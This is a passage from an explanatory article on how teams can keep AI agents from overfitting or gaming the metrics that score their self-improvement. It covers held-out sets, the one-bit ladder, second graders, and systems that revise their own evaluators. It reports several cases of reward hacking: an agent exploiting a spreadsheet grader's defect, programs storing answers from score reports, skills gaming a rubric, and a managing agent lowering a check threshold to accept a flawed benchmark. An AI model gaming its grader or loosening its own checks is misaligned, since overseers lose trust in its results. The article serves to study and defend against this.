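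Agents that are simply trying to improve a program do much less damage. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a small language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. Their simplest rule kept whichever change scored best on the same 2,000 examples. By the end, the total improvement measured on those examples was only 0.43 percentage points higher than the true improvement of 7.04 points. Individual decisions were less reliable. Over 30 runs, 75 of about 390 accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data.

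### What to tell the agent

Per-example results are the most useful for debugging and the easiest to misuse, as when the Codex programs stored verse numbers from their score report. A team can release them for the search set but should withhold them for any set that serves as a check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one such loop, in which the managing program keeps test cases out of every agent's prompt and extracts only the overall pass rate after each iteration.

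The size of the held-out set matters as much as its secrecy. In the loop's largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, though the paper treats it as good evidence that the improvement carried over. Its other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and it uses none for suites of fewer than 20 cases.

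Releasing one number is safer than releasing details, but a rubric or a benchmark with several tasks produces several numbers. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested how much the extra numbers matter. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with programs that randomly chose which of two models would answer each question, then combined the promising programs by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a program's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a program's score on every task unless an earlier program had scored at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

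On average, the final program ranked first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials with the single score and 95.2% with the task scores. It never ranked first on the held-out questions. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

Their theory explains why more criteria make it worse. A leaderboard with a single score reveals little because few submissions set a record, but with many criteria it reveals more because far more submissions are the best at something. If users may weight the criteria as they like, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k, for a fixed number of criteria. Once the number of criteria reaches a modest multiple of log k, the number of examples needed grows with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles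 log k but multiplies √k by ten. A team that uses a rubric can therefore show the agent each criterion's score on the search set, but should release at most the total on the held-out set.

Reporting only "accepted" or "rejected" reveals less than reporting a number. In Guo and colleagues' Breakout runs, most models did worse when they also saw the audit's scores. Releasing nothing until the end is safest, but then the team can't use the held-out set to notice problems during the run. AIRA2's evaluation withheld the examples for its final choice in this way.

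### The one-bit ladder

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) shows how far a score can be trusted if the agent receives only one bit per attempt, which tells it whether it has improved on the best so far. The method adapts Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which releases a rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

```
best_error = infinity
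answers = []
repeat up to 50 times:
    model = agent's next model, based on training data and answers
    error = model's error on the hidden validation set
    if error < best_error:
        best_error = error
        save model
        add "improved" to answers
        stop if this is the 7th improvement
    else:
        add "not improved" to answers
```

The guarantee comes from counting the models that the agent could have produced. With its training data and random seeds fixed, the agent's next model depends only on the answers so far, so each sequence of answers leads to one model. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The second improvement can come at any of the other 49 attempts, so it could be any of 49 models. The seventh could be any of about 14 million, the number of ways to choose six attempts out of 49.

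For one model chosen without the validation data, the chance that its validation error is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of validation examples. Multiplying this by the number of possible models, N, covers all of them at once. Setting the product equal to an allowed failure probability δ gives

ε = √(ln(2N / δ) / (2n))

Bertran and colleagues allow a total failure probability of 5%, split evenly over the seven improvements, so δ is 0.05 / 7. With 5,000 validation examples, ε is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. ε only about doubles while N grows 14 million times larger, because ε depends on the logarithm of N. The team must choose the limits of 50 attempts and seven improvements before the run, because choosing them afterwards to get a narrower interval would invalidate the guarantee.

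The width depends much more on the number of examples. With 200 validation examples, the width would be 12 points at the first improvement and 23 at the seventh, which is too wide for most decisions. The ladder therefore suits metrics that a computer can apply to thousands of examples, rather than human labels.

Bertran and colleagues tested the one-bit limit with Claude Opus agents on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Agents that received one bit did as well as agents that saw the full score, or slightly better, on separate holdout data. On the five classification tasks, a tighter version of the formula gave widths between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the gaps between validation and holdout results were at most 1.9 points. The agents that saw full scores didn't visibly overfit either, so in these runs the one-bit limit provided a guarantee but did little to improve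 the models.

Parallel agents need a shared limit on attempts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples the original Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts submitting to it. Eight agents with 50 attempts each should count as one search with 400 attempts, and each attempt should be compared with the best score across all eight.

The ladder's guarantee covers the saved model's score, not whether each accepted change was a real improvement. A slightly worse model can still beat the best score by luck. REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, accepts a change only after a statistical test. It counts the examples that only the new version gets right and those that only the old version gets right, then calculates how often equally good versions would differ by that much in the new version's favour. The agent learns only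 the decision. The test gets stricter as the search goes on, to allow for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. The smallest improvement it can reliably detect is roughly

√(2d · ln(2 / δ) / n)

where d is the share of examples on which the two versions differ and δ is the error probability allowed for that comparison. With 2,000 examples, eight candidates per round and d = 0.10, this is 2.7 points in the first round. By round 100, after three accepted changes, it is 6.0 points.

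In the experiment with 2,000 examples, REUSE accepted about three changes per run, and none was a false improvement. Its final gain was 7.02 points, almost the same as the 7.04 from always taking the best score. The stricter test made the record of progress more trustworthy but did not produce a better classifier. A simpler correction, which divides the allowed error evenly among all 1,600 possible comparisons, also accepted no false improvements but gained only 2.35 points. These results come from one classification dataset.

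### Reproducing a result from a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues also propose a test for runs in which the agent has seen full scores. A model reads the agent's notes and best program, then summarises the strategy in a prompt of, say, 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent receives this prompt and the training data, but not the validation data, the original code or the notes. If it reaches a similar validation score, the original result probably came from a strategy that works in general, because answers memorised from thousands of validation examples would not fit into 64 tokens.

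In normal runs, most strategies still worked after being summarized. The fresh agent matched the original validation result to within 5%, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints (versions that set a new best score), even with prompts of only 32 tokens. One prompt for a text classifier named only a pretrained model and a few training settings. Agents that received an empty prompt did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries did help.

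Bertran and colleagues then encouraged overfitting to find out whether the test catches it. They gave agents the validation examples with their labels and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, or added wrong labels to it. The agents trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

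| | Failed to reproduce | Reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Honest | 6 | 58 | 64 |

The fresh agents, now with 128-token prompts, reproduced none of the 38 overfitted results and 58 of the 64 honest ones. Used to flag overfitting, the test had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%. If only 5% of a team's results were overfitted, the test would flag 50 overfitted and 89 honest results in every 1,000, so most flags would be false alarms. A flag is a reason to test on fresh data rather than proof of overfitting, because a short prompt can also leave out details that a good strategy needs.

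The perfect sensitivity applies to agents that trained directly on the validation data. Bertran and colleagues chose this extreme case deliberately, and the result provides little evidence about milder overfitting. A successful reproduction also doesn't put a useful limit on the error. The paper's bound for the fresh agent's model has to cover every possible prompt. For 32-token prompts, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound is about 20 percentage points wide.

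### What a second grader adds

The ladder and the reproduction test address the data gap, and only for a metric that stays fixed. Neither can show that the metric matches the intended objective. The support chatbot's test score of 0.88 could have been accurate by the ladder's standard, although people rated only 61% of its answers good. The chatbot could also have passed the reproduction test, because a trick that inflates a grader's scores may be short. "Always promise a refund" fits into 32 tokens and would raise the score on new complaints as well as old ones.

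The guarantees also assume that the agent learns about the validation data only through the controlled answers. This assumption fails if the model memorised the data during its original training. The guarantees cover only new examples drawn from the same source. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argue that the held-out examples should match how general an agent is supposed to be. An agent meant to handle complaints about any product needs to be tested on unfamiliar products, not just on new complaints about familiar ones.

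Checking the metric requires a different grader. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes such a check, using a framework in which models grade work one criterion at a time. A small model reviewed ten scientific papers under a vague one-line instruction. Gemini-3-Flash graded the reviews against ten criteria, then used its own feedback to rewrite the instruction once. Having GPT-5.4 rewrite the instruction instead produced almost the same result (0.86 against 0.85). GPT-5.4-mini, which had no part in the revision, then graded newly generated reviews.

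| Instructions for the reviewer | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| After the revision | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Curated by experts | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The revision raised scores under both graders, but the gain was 0.38 under Gemini and only 0.16 under the second grader. The revised instructions also went from scoring slightly above the experts' version to slightly below it. The experts' version, which nobody had optimised for Gemini, scored only 0.04 lower under the second grader, while the revised version scored 0.11 lower. This would fit with some of the gain having come from satisfying Gemini specifically. With ten papers, though, the difference could easily be chance, and because the second grader read different reviews, the effect of changing the grader can't be separated from the effect of changing the reviews. A team can avoid mixing these effects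 by saving the reviews and having both graders score the same set.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a similar check on a model trained by reinforcement learning with Gemini's grades as the reward. Gemini's grades showed a gain of 0.039 on 81 prompts at the best of ten checkpoints, which was selected using those same prompts. GPT-5.4-mini's grades of newly generated answers showed a gain of 0.023, which was not statistically significant.

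Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both can make the same mistakes, such as scoring too leniently or failing to penalise padding. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.17 too high on average on a 0-to-1 scale and recognised only 14% of the overlong replies. A second grader with the same weaknesses would agree with it. Voting did not help in a related comparison, where a panel of three model families matched 57.1% of the labels and Gemini alone matched 60.4%.

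Two graders that use the same rubric will share its omissions. If no criterion mentions false promises, both can approve a reply that contains one. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that "consistency cannot establish construct validity", meaning that agreement doesn't show that a rubric measures what it is supposed to. A second grader is therefore best used as a cheap signal to help the team decide when to have people label fresh outputs.

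### Dividing 300 human labels

Suppose the team with the complaint replies can afford 300 human labels, each an agreed verdict on one reply. It could divide them like this:

| Stage | Labels | What people label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 100 | Random replies from the starting prompt | Is the grader good enough to use? |
| During the run | 60 | Three batches of 20 replies that the grader passed | Should the run continue? |
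| After the run | 140 | 120 random replies from the final prompt, mixed with 20 from the first stage | Is the final prompt better? |

The first 100 labels show whether the grader is worth optimising against. If 40 of the replies are bad and the grader catches 28, its specificity is 0.70, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.82. That interval is too wide for the correction formula to give a precise rate, but it rules out a grader that passes most bad replies. If the grader does pass most of them, the team still has 200 labels for testing a better one. The first 100 also provide a baseline of 60% good replies.

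The audits sample only replies that passed, because a loop that exploits the grader produces more and more bad replies that pass. At the start, 17% of passing replies are bad (24 of 138 in the original sample). The team could stop the run if at least 8 of the 20 replies in an audit are bad. At the starting rate, this would happen by chance in about 1.4% of audits. If the share of bad replies rose to half, one audit would catch it 87% of the time. It would catch a rise to 30% only 23% of the time, so these audits can catch a collapse but not a slow decline. The team can hold an audit when the second grader's scores stop rising along with the first's. The agent should learn only whether the run continues.

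The final 120 replies should answer complaints that nobody has used before, and the team should choose the final prompt before anyone labels the replies. If people rate 90 of them good, the improvement over the baseline is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 12. If they rate 84 good, the improvement is 10 points with a margin of 13, and the new prompt might be no better than the old one. As before, the 20 old replies are there to reveal a large change in the labellers' standards.

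If the team spent all 300 labels at the end, with 150 for each prompt, the margin in the first case would shrink only from 12 points to about 10. The check before the run and the three audits therefore widen the margin by about two points. For a search that tries only a few prompts, the team could skip the audits and use those labels in the final test, but a long unattended run justifies more audits.

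The team can use the audit labels afterwards to repair the grader. It can use the final 120 labels as a test only once. If the result leads to another change in the prompt, the team needs new labels to test the next version.

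## Revising the metric during the run

If an audit finds that half of the complaint replies that pass the grader promise refunds the company doesn't give, the team can stop the run or repair the grader and continue. Repairing the grader may make the search useful again, but it also changes the metric mid-run, which is how the Atari agents came to keep bad programs. Several systems published in 2026 make such changes routinely because their designers think a fixed metric would limit their agents.

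### The case for changing it

The University of Cambridge blog post *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) observes that self-improving systems get better for a while and then plateau at a level that depends on how good the system is and how well it measures improvement. According to *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, a fixed metric limits a search when the task has no benchmark, when evaluation is slow or uninformative, and when agents have reached the top of a benchmark's scale or learned to game it. Writing scientific papers, for example, has no benchmark. Published decisions on human papers can be used to test a reviewer, but there is no answer key for a paper that an agent has yet to write.

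In one of the paper's experiments, an agent wrote papers for a model reviewer that served as a fixed metric. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the agent's validation papers, so its decisions could no longer distinguish a better writing agent from a worse one.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) adds that a weak agent fails in obvious ways, while a stronger one produces plausible work whose errors take closer inspection to find. A grader that was accurate on early outputs can therefore become inaccurate without changing, as the complaint grader did when the only errors left to catch were false promises.

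*EvoSkill v2* (2026) argues instead that the user should supply the grader and check it before the run. An earlier version of the system, set to maximise its score on a spreadsheet benchmark, found a defect in the benchmark's grader. It wrote a skill that told the agent to repair the text of a formula and never recalculate it. Hiding the test tasks did not prevent this, because the defect was in the grader. Both sides accept that metrics have defects that only optimisation reveals, but they disagree about whether an agent should repair them during the run.

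### Double Ratchet: small detectors and two anchor sets

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang et al., July 2026) describes Double Ratchet, which runs two loops side by side. One revises an agent's skills, and the other revises the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors, each looking for one kind of defect. For the complaint replies, one detector might flag promised refunds and another replies that ignore the complaint. A person can read the list of detectors and see why a reply scored badly, which is harder when a judge prompt gives one overall mark.

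The metric loop searches for combinations of detectors that agree with an anchor set of ten trusted labels. It also uses consensus on unlabelled outputs, which gives it far more than ten examples. An audit then compares the metric with a separate anchor set that the loop never reads.

The held-out anchor is necessary because a metric can easily match ten labels by luck. A metric that graded by coin flip would match all ten once in 1,024 tries on average, so a loop that tried 1,000 such metrics would have a 62% chance of finding at least one match. Real candidates are better than coin flips and resemble one another, but a long search still tends to find some that fit the ten labels and little else. Even if a single metric chosen in advance matched all ten, its true accuracy could be as low as 72%, the lower end of the 95% interval.

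Zhang and colleagues tested Double Ratchet on Python problems, business database queries, and reports with no reference answers. On held-out tasks, its gain was 88% to 110% of the gain from the same skill loop driven by ground truth or the best available rubric. Because a ratio of two small gains is sensitive to chance, a figure above 100% doesn't show that the evolved metric is better than ground truth.

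When Zhang and colleagues removed the rules that tied the metric to its anchors, it collapsed into a detector that carried no useful information. Removing the process for managing the detectors over time did not have this effect. The metric probably collapsed because detectors can agree without being right. Detectors that never flag anything agree on every output, and a few labelled bad outputs are enough to expose them.

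Even with anchors, the evolved skills began to game the rubric for reports, and an independent judge caught it. Adding one detector fixed the problem, after which a judge with knowledge of the task preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of pairs, excluding ties. A small set of labels fixed before a run is unlikely to include an exploit that emerges during it, so a loop like this one also needs a judge outside the loop.

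### One frozen evaluator at a time

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change helps. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, published in June 2026, relies on scores instead of proofs. It keeps an archive of versions, each containing the code for some working agents, their evaluators and a meta-agent that edits all of them. It divides each run into epochs.

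1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one evaluator for each job that needs one. That evaluator scores every agent until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agent also edits evaluators. The system tests these challengers on a ground-truth anchor, such as human decisions to accept or reject 100 papers.
3. At the end of the epoch, the challenger with the best anchor score replaces the frozen evaluator. If no challenger beats it, the old evaluator stays.
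4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Results that did not depend on it, such as those from a benchmark's own tests, remain.

The anchor score is a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, so that a challenger can't win on a short lucky streak. With S correct verdicts and F wrong ones, the score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how likely each accuracy is given those results. A challenger that gets 9 of 10 verdicts right scores 0.64, so it doesn't replace an incumbent that gets 80 of 100 right and scores 0.73.

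Erasing scores takes extra computing time, because the new evaluator has to grade old work again. The system saves the outputs and regrades them only when the search returns to the version that produced them. Each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, so a run of B evaluations would need fewer than 2B regrades even if the system regraded everything at every checkpoint (1 + 2 + 4 + … + B < 2B). In a run without erasure, scores from retired reviewers piled up until replacements stopped and the search kept revisiting the same versions.

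*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* also limits how much worse a replacement can be. Let Q be an evaluator's exact score on the whole anchor set, and let η be the largest error in the system's estimates of Q. If the system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

Suppose η is 0.05. An incumbent with an exact score of 0.80 might get an estimate of 0.75, and a challenger with an exact score just above 0.70 might get an estimate just above 0.75. The challenger would replace the incumbent, and the exact score would fall by almost 0.10, twice the estimation error. If the system runs every evaluator on the full anchor set, η is zero and Q rises with every replacement.

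This guarantee covers only the anchor examples. Choosing among many evaluators on the same examples can overfit to those examples, just as choosing among many programs can. An evaluator may also perform well on the anchor examples but badly on what the agents produce.

### What the frozen evaluators added

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks with their own tests. The baseline search used only the fixed evaluation, while the Red Queen search added a model reviewer that graded each patch and changed between epochs. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the best coding agent from the Red Queen search solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the baseline's best solved 21 (75.0%). The difference is only two tasks, and it comes from one search of each kind. On Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, the scores were 119 of 166 tasks (71.7%) for Red Queen and 116 (69.9%)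 for the baseline.

The reviewers' verdicts may have had little to do with the gain on DeepSWE. The winning agent appeared after three of the eleven replacements, and every reviewer except the last accepted at least 82% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no guidance. The edits themselves could also explain the gain, because 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the coder and reviewer shared, or changed both. A search that edited reviewers in the same way but replaced their verdicts with random ones would show whether the verdicts mattered.

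The anchor did eventually lead to a better reviewer. On 337 patches that both the final reviewer and an earlier one judged, the final reviewer accepted 19% of the failing patches, while the earlier reviewers accepted 85%. But it also accepted only 47% of the passing patches, down from 89%, so much of the change came from the final reviewer being stricter with all patches.

The paper-writing agents had no benchmark to guide their search, so the learned reviewer was their only signal. Afterwards, a panel of four model reviewers judged 100 papers from each agent.

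| Reviewer on the panel | Accepts from baseline writer | Accepts from best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer published with *Hyperagents* | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer found by the baseline search | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer found by the Red Queen search | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

Finding the best writer took about five times as much computing as finding the baseline writer. With a similar amount of computing to the baseline, the Red Queen writer averaged 38.8%. The lead remains when the system's own reviewer is excluded, with averages of 43.7% and 25.7%. But no person judged any of these papers, and the acceptance rate for the same 100 papers ranges from 5% to 86% depending on the reviewer. The experiment shows that the writer became better at getting papers accepted by model reviewers, but it doesn't show that the writer produced better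 science.

The results for proof writing were less favourable. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline. Without the Red Queen's own grader on the panel, the prover averaged 4.03 and the pipeline averaged 4.08.

The paper experiments also show how anchors can mislead. The reviewer from the baseline search agreed with 88% of the human decisions on human-written papers, more than any other reviewer. It accepted 45% of those papers, but 64% to 86% of agent-written papers. To counter this, the Red Queen search rewarded new reviewers for rejecting generated papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the Red Queen writers' papers, but it agreed with only 80% of the human decisions. Selecting on the human papers alone would therefore have favoured the reviewer that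 was most lenient towards agents. Similar acceptance rates don't prove that the new reviewer is fair, because nobody knows how many of the generated papers deserved acceptance.

The reward-design experiment, which tested for jumping after a search on walking, mainly changed the tasks rather than the evaluator. In five searches that began on open ground, the researchers later added obstacles in the robot's path and gave some credit for holding a straight course. Rewards from these searches produced an average jump score of 0.365, against 0.306 from five searches that kept the original task, with six trials per search. All five searches with added obstacles produced jumping, compared with three of the other five, but this difference could be chance. If obstacles made no difference and eight of the ten searches happened to produce jumping, all five obstacle searches would be among those eight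 22% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it supports varying the search examples more than it supports revising a metric.

### DUET: updating a grader without labels

Double Ratchet and the Red Queen system both depend on trusted labels to decide which metric to keep. DUET, from October 2026, revises its grader without them. Its solver does the task, and its grader scores the result and writes a critique. A third agent edits one prompt at a time, the grader's in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered ones. This agent reads the solver's work, the grader's reports and the history of earlier edits. The number of edits allowed per round shrinks as the run goes on.

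Gao and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose the final versions and decide when to stop, though they report comparable results with a fixed number of rounds and without the set. They tested DUET on financial questions, customer service (τ²-bench), spreadsheet deliverables from professional work (GDPval) and spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench). Solver scores come from each benchmark's own evaluator. Grader agreement is how often the grader and that evaluator scored the same output in a pair higher. All figures are averages of three runs.

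| Benchmark | Solver at start | Solver after DUET | Same updates, benchmark's own grader | Grader agreement, before and after DUET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 92.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 67.9, 75.0 |
| τ²-bench | 80.3 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 88.7, 89.3 |
| GDPval | 47.6 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 68.4, 78.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 72.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 71.9, 72.8 |

On all four benchmarks, DUET's solver beat the solvers from two rival methods that kept the initial grader fixed. The rivals also update the solver differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a changing grader. Gao and colleagues tested DUET itself with a fixed grader only on the financial questions, where the full method did best.

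Other runs on the same benchmark suggest that most of the solver's gain did not require a better grader. When DUET started from deliberately harmful prompts, the solver's score rose from 91.1 to 95.8, while grader agreement rose only from 68.0 to 68.8. When DUET took training tasks in turn instead of favouring those whose scores were changing, the solver reached 95.9 even though grader agreement fell to 62.7.

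The evidence that a changing solver helps the grader is stronger. With the solver fixed, grader agreement rose only from 67.9 to 68.8, compared with 75.0 when the solver and grader both changed. This makes sense if the grader learns mainly from new kinds of mistake. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation used no human judgements, so any faults in the benchmarks' evaluators also affect the agreement figures.

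### What "without external feedback" leaves in

In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) go further, claiming to improve an agent and its evaluator together without external feedback. Their method works within a single task and then resets. The agent makes two attempts in each of three rounds. Its evaluator inspects the results with tools and lists which requirements are satisfied, violated or undecided. In a budget workbook, the evaluator at first checked only labels and headers, but after revision it read the expense and revenue cells.

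An editor proposes changes to the agent, the evaluator or both. To test a new evaluator, a fixed reviewer compares its report with the old evaluator's report on the same attempts. The reviewer reads the two reports in both orders, and the new evaluator replaces the old one only if its report wins both times. A new version of the agent is adopted only if one of its own attempts wins, so the system can return an earlier attempt as the answer without adopting a new agent.

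The table gives pass rates for office workflows (AutomationBench) and bank customer service (τ³ Banking), and average rubric scores for GDPval.

| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| Best of six, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
| Strongest rival without benchmark scores | 33.7 | 45.4 | 80.1 |
| Verify by Doing, evaluator fixed | 35.4 | 47.1 | 81.1 |
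| Verify by Doing, full method | 37.0 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| Search using benchmark scores | 42.6 | 56.4 | 83.6 |

Lin and colleagues use "external feedback" to mean benchmark scores and reference labels. The evaluator can still inspect the saved state of the applications, which the agent cannot make correct just by saying it is. Inspecting this state helped more than revising the evaluator's instructions did. Removing the inspections lowered the score on AutomationBench by 2.7 points, while freezing the instructions lowered it by 1.6.

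Revising the evaluator raised scores by 1.3 to 2.4 points across the three benchmarks. Each gain is about the size of the variation between runs, though all three are positive. In a cleaner test, the initial and final evaluators chose from the same six attempts. The final evaluators' choices had a pass rate 4.6 points higher, which can't be due to better attempts.

The strongest competing system on AutomationBench and GDPval was a version of the Red Queen system without its labelled anchors. Lin and colleagues had removed the anchors, which determine which evaluator to trust, so beating this version does not show that anchors are unnecessary. The search that used benchmark scores also stayed ahead on every benchmark.

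Verify by Doing still accepted harmful changes to the agent. On AutomationBench, 22% of the accepted changes with a measurable effect made the output worse. Such mistakes have little time to accumulate over three rounds and a reset, but in a long run later changes would build on them. The agent, evaluator and reviewer also ran on the same model, so they can misread evidence in the same way. In one finance task, the system treated a file's timestamp as the business date and chose a failing output. The claim therefore holds for short runs on tasks that leave an inspectable record. The experiments don't test whether an evaluator stays accurate over a long run with no labels.

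### Why two metrics can't share a curve

*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an evaluator that saved money by reading only the beginning and end of long answers. For long research reports, it typically received about 6% of the text. When it read the full text, the score for the same reports fell from 0.92 to 0.79. A chart that joined the two scores would show a decline even though the reports had not changed.

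Suppose the agent then improves the reports, and both evaluators score the old and new versions. The figures in the bottom row are invented.

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old reports | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| New reports | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The dashboard goes from 0.92 to 0.84, a fall of 0.08. Scoring the old reports with the new evaluator separates the change in the reports from the change in the metric:

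0.84 − 0.92 = (0.84 − 0.79) + (0.79 − 0.92) = 0.05 − 0.13

The reports improved by 0.05 on the new scale, and changing the evaluator lowered the score by 0.13. Adding 0.13 to every later score would not correct the chart, because it would put the new reports at 0.97, while the old evaluator scores them at 0.95. The difference between two metrics depends on what they are grading, and two metrics can even rank the same two programs in opposite orders. The only safe way to convert scores is to save the outputs and score them again.

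Comparisons between runs need the same caution. In the paper-writing tests, the run with a fixed reviewer ended with a 100% acceptance rate and the full Red Queen system with 90%. Each rate came from the run's own reviewer, and the fixed reviewer agreed with human decisions less often than the Red Queen system's did.

One curve can show scores from the whole run if the evaluation never changes, as in Liang and colleagues' hidden scoring of saved versions. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) plots a similar curve using a fixed set of tasks, with the agent's learning switched off during each test.

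The outside curve is also a check on the revised metric. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that the numbers a team naturally watches, such as the rejection rate, all depend on the loop's own verifier. They can therefore look good while bad outputs build up in the verifier's blind spots, as the false promises did. The paper tests this in a controlled model of such a loop, so the size of the effect in real systems is still unknown.

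### Changing a metric mid-run

A team that expects to revise its metric can prepare for it as follows.

1. Before the run, write down what will trigger a change and what a new metric must do to be accepted. Keep both rules out of the agents' reach. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes agents that build benchmarks, reports that a managing agent misread a warning from one of its checks and lowered a threshold from 80 to 60. It then accepted a benchmark on which three pass rates lay within 0.012 of one another, and the researchers had to retract that acceptance.
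2. Divide the human labels into a working set that the metric's writer may read, a held-out set for deciding between metrics, and a final test set that plays no part in either. *SkillCoach* (2026) revises rubrics on 10 attempts and accepts them on up to 5 that it hides from the revising model. Five can expose a broken rubric but not one that is slightly worse.
3. When the trigger fires, pause the search and save the program, the metric and the outputs. Have people label fresh outputs to find out whether the metric is really at fault, since a score near 100% may also mean that the agent has solved the task.
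4. Add examples of the new failure to both the working set and the held-out set. The complaint team's audits covered only replies that had passed, so it should add some that failed. Otherwise it can't see whether a stricter grader has begun to reject good work.
5. Have a model revise the metric, preferably one defect at a time, so that the team can trace any new mistake to a particular edit.
6. Run the old and new metrics on the same held-out outputs. Count false passes and false fails separately, and keep the old metric if the result is close. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* also requires a new version to pass regression checks on every component, so that a better average can't hide one part that has become worse.
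7. Set aside every score that depended on the old metric. Score the starting version, the current version and the best rejected candidates again, then choose which one to continue from. The old metric may have rejected the best of them.
8. Freeze the new metric until the next planned checkpoint. Mark the break on the chart, and plot the fixed outside evaluation beneath it.
9. Replace the held-out labels after a few such decisions, because repeated choices fit the metric to them.

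For the comparison in step 6, suppose the complaint team has held out 100 labelled replies and added a check for false promises to its grader.

| | Old grader | Revised grader |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed, of 60 | 57 | 54 |
| Bad replies caught, of 40 | 20 | 34 |

The revised grader corrects 16 of the old one's mistakes and makes 5 new ones. If the two were equally accurate, a result at least this favourable to the revised grader would occur about 1.3% of the time. The team therefore has good reason to switch, provided it can accept losing three more good replies in 60. With only ten held-out labels, the graders would disagree on about two replies, and an equally accurate revised grader would be right on both a quarter of the time by chance.
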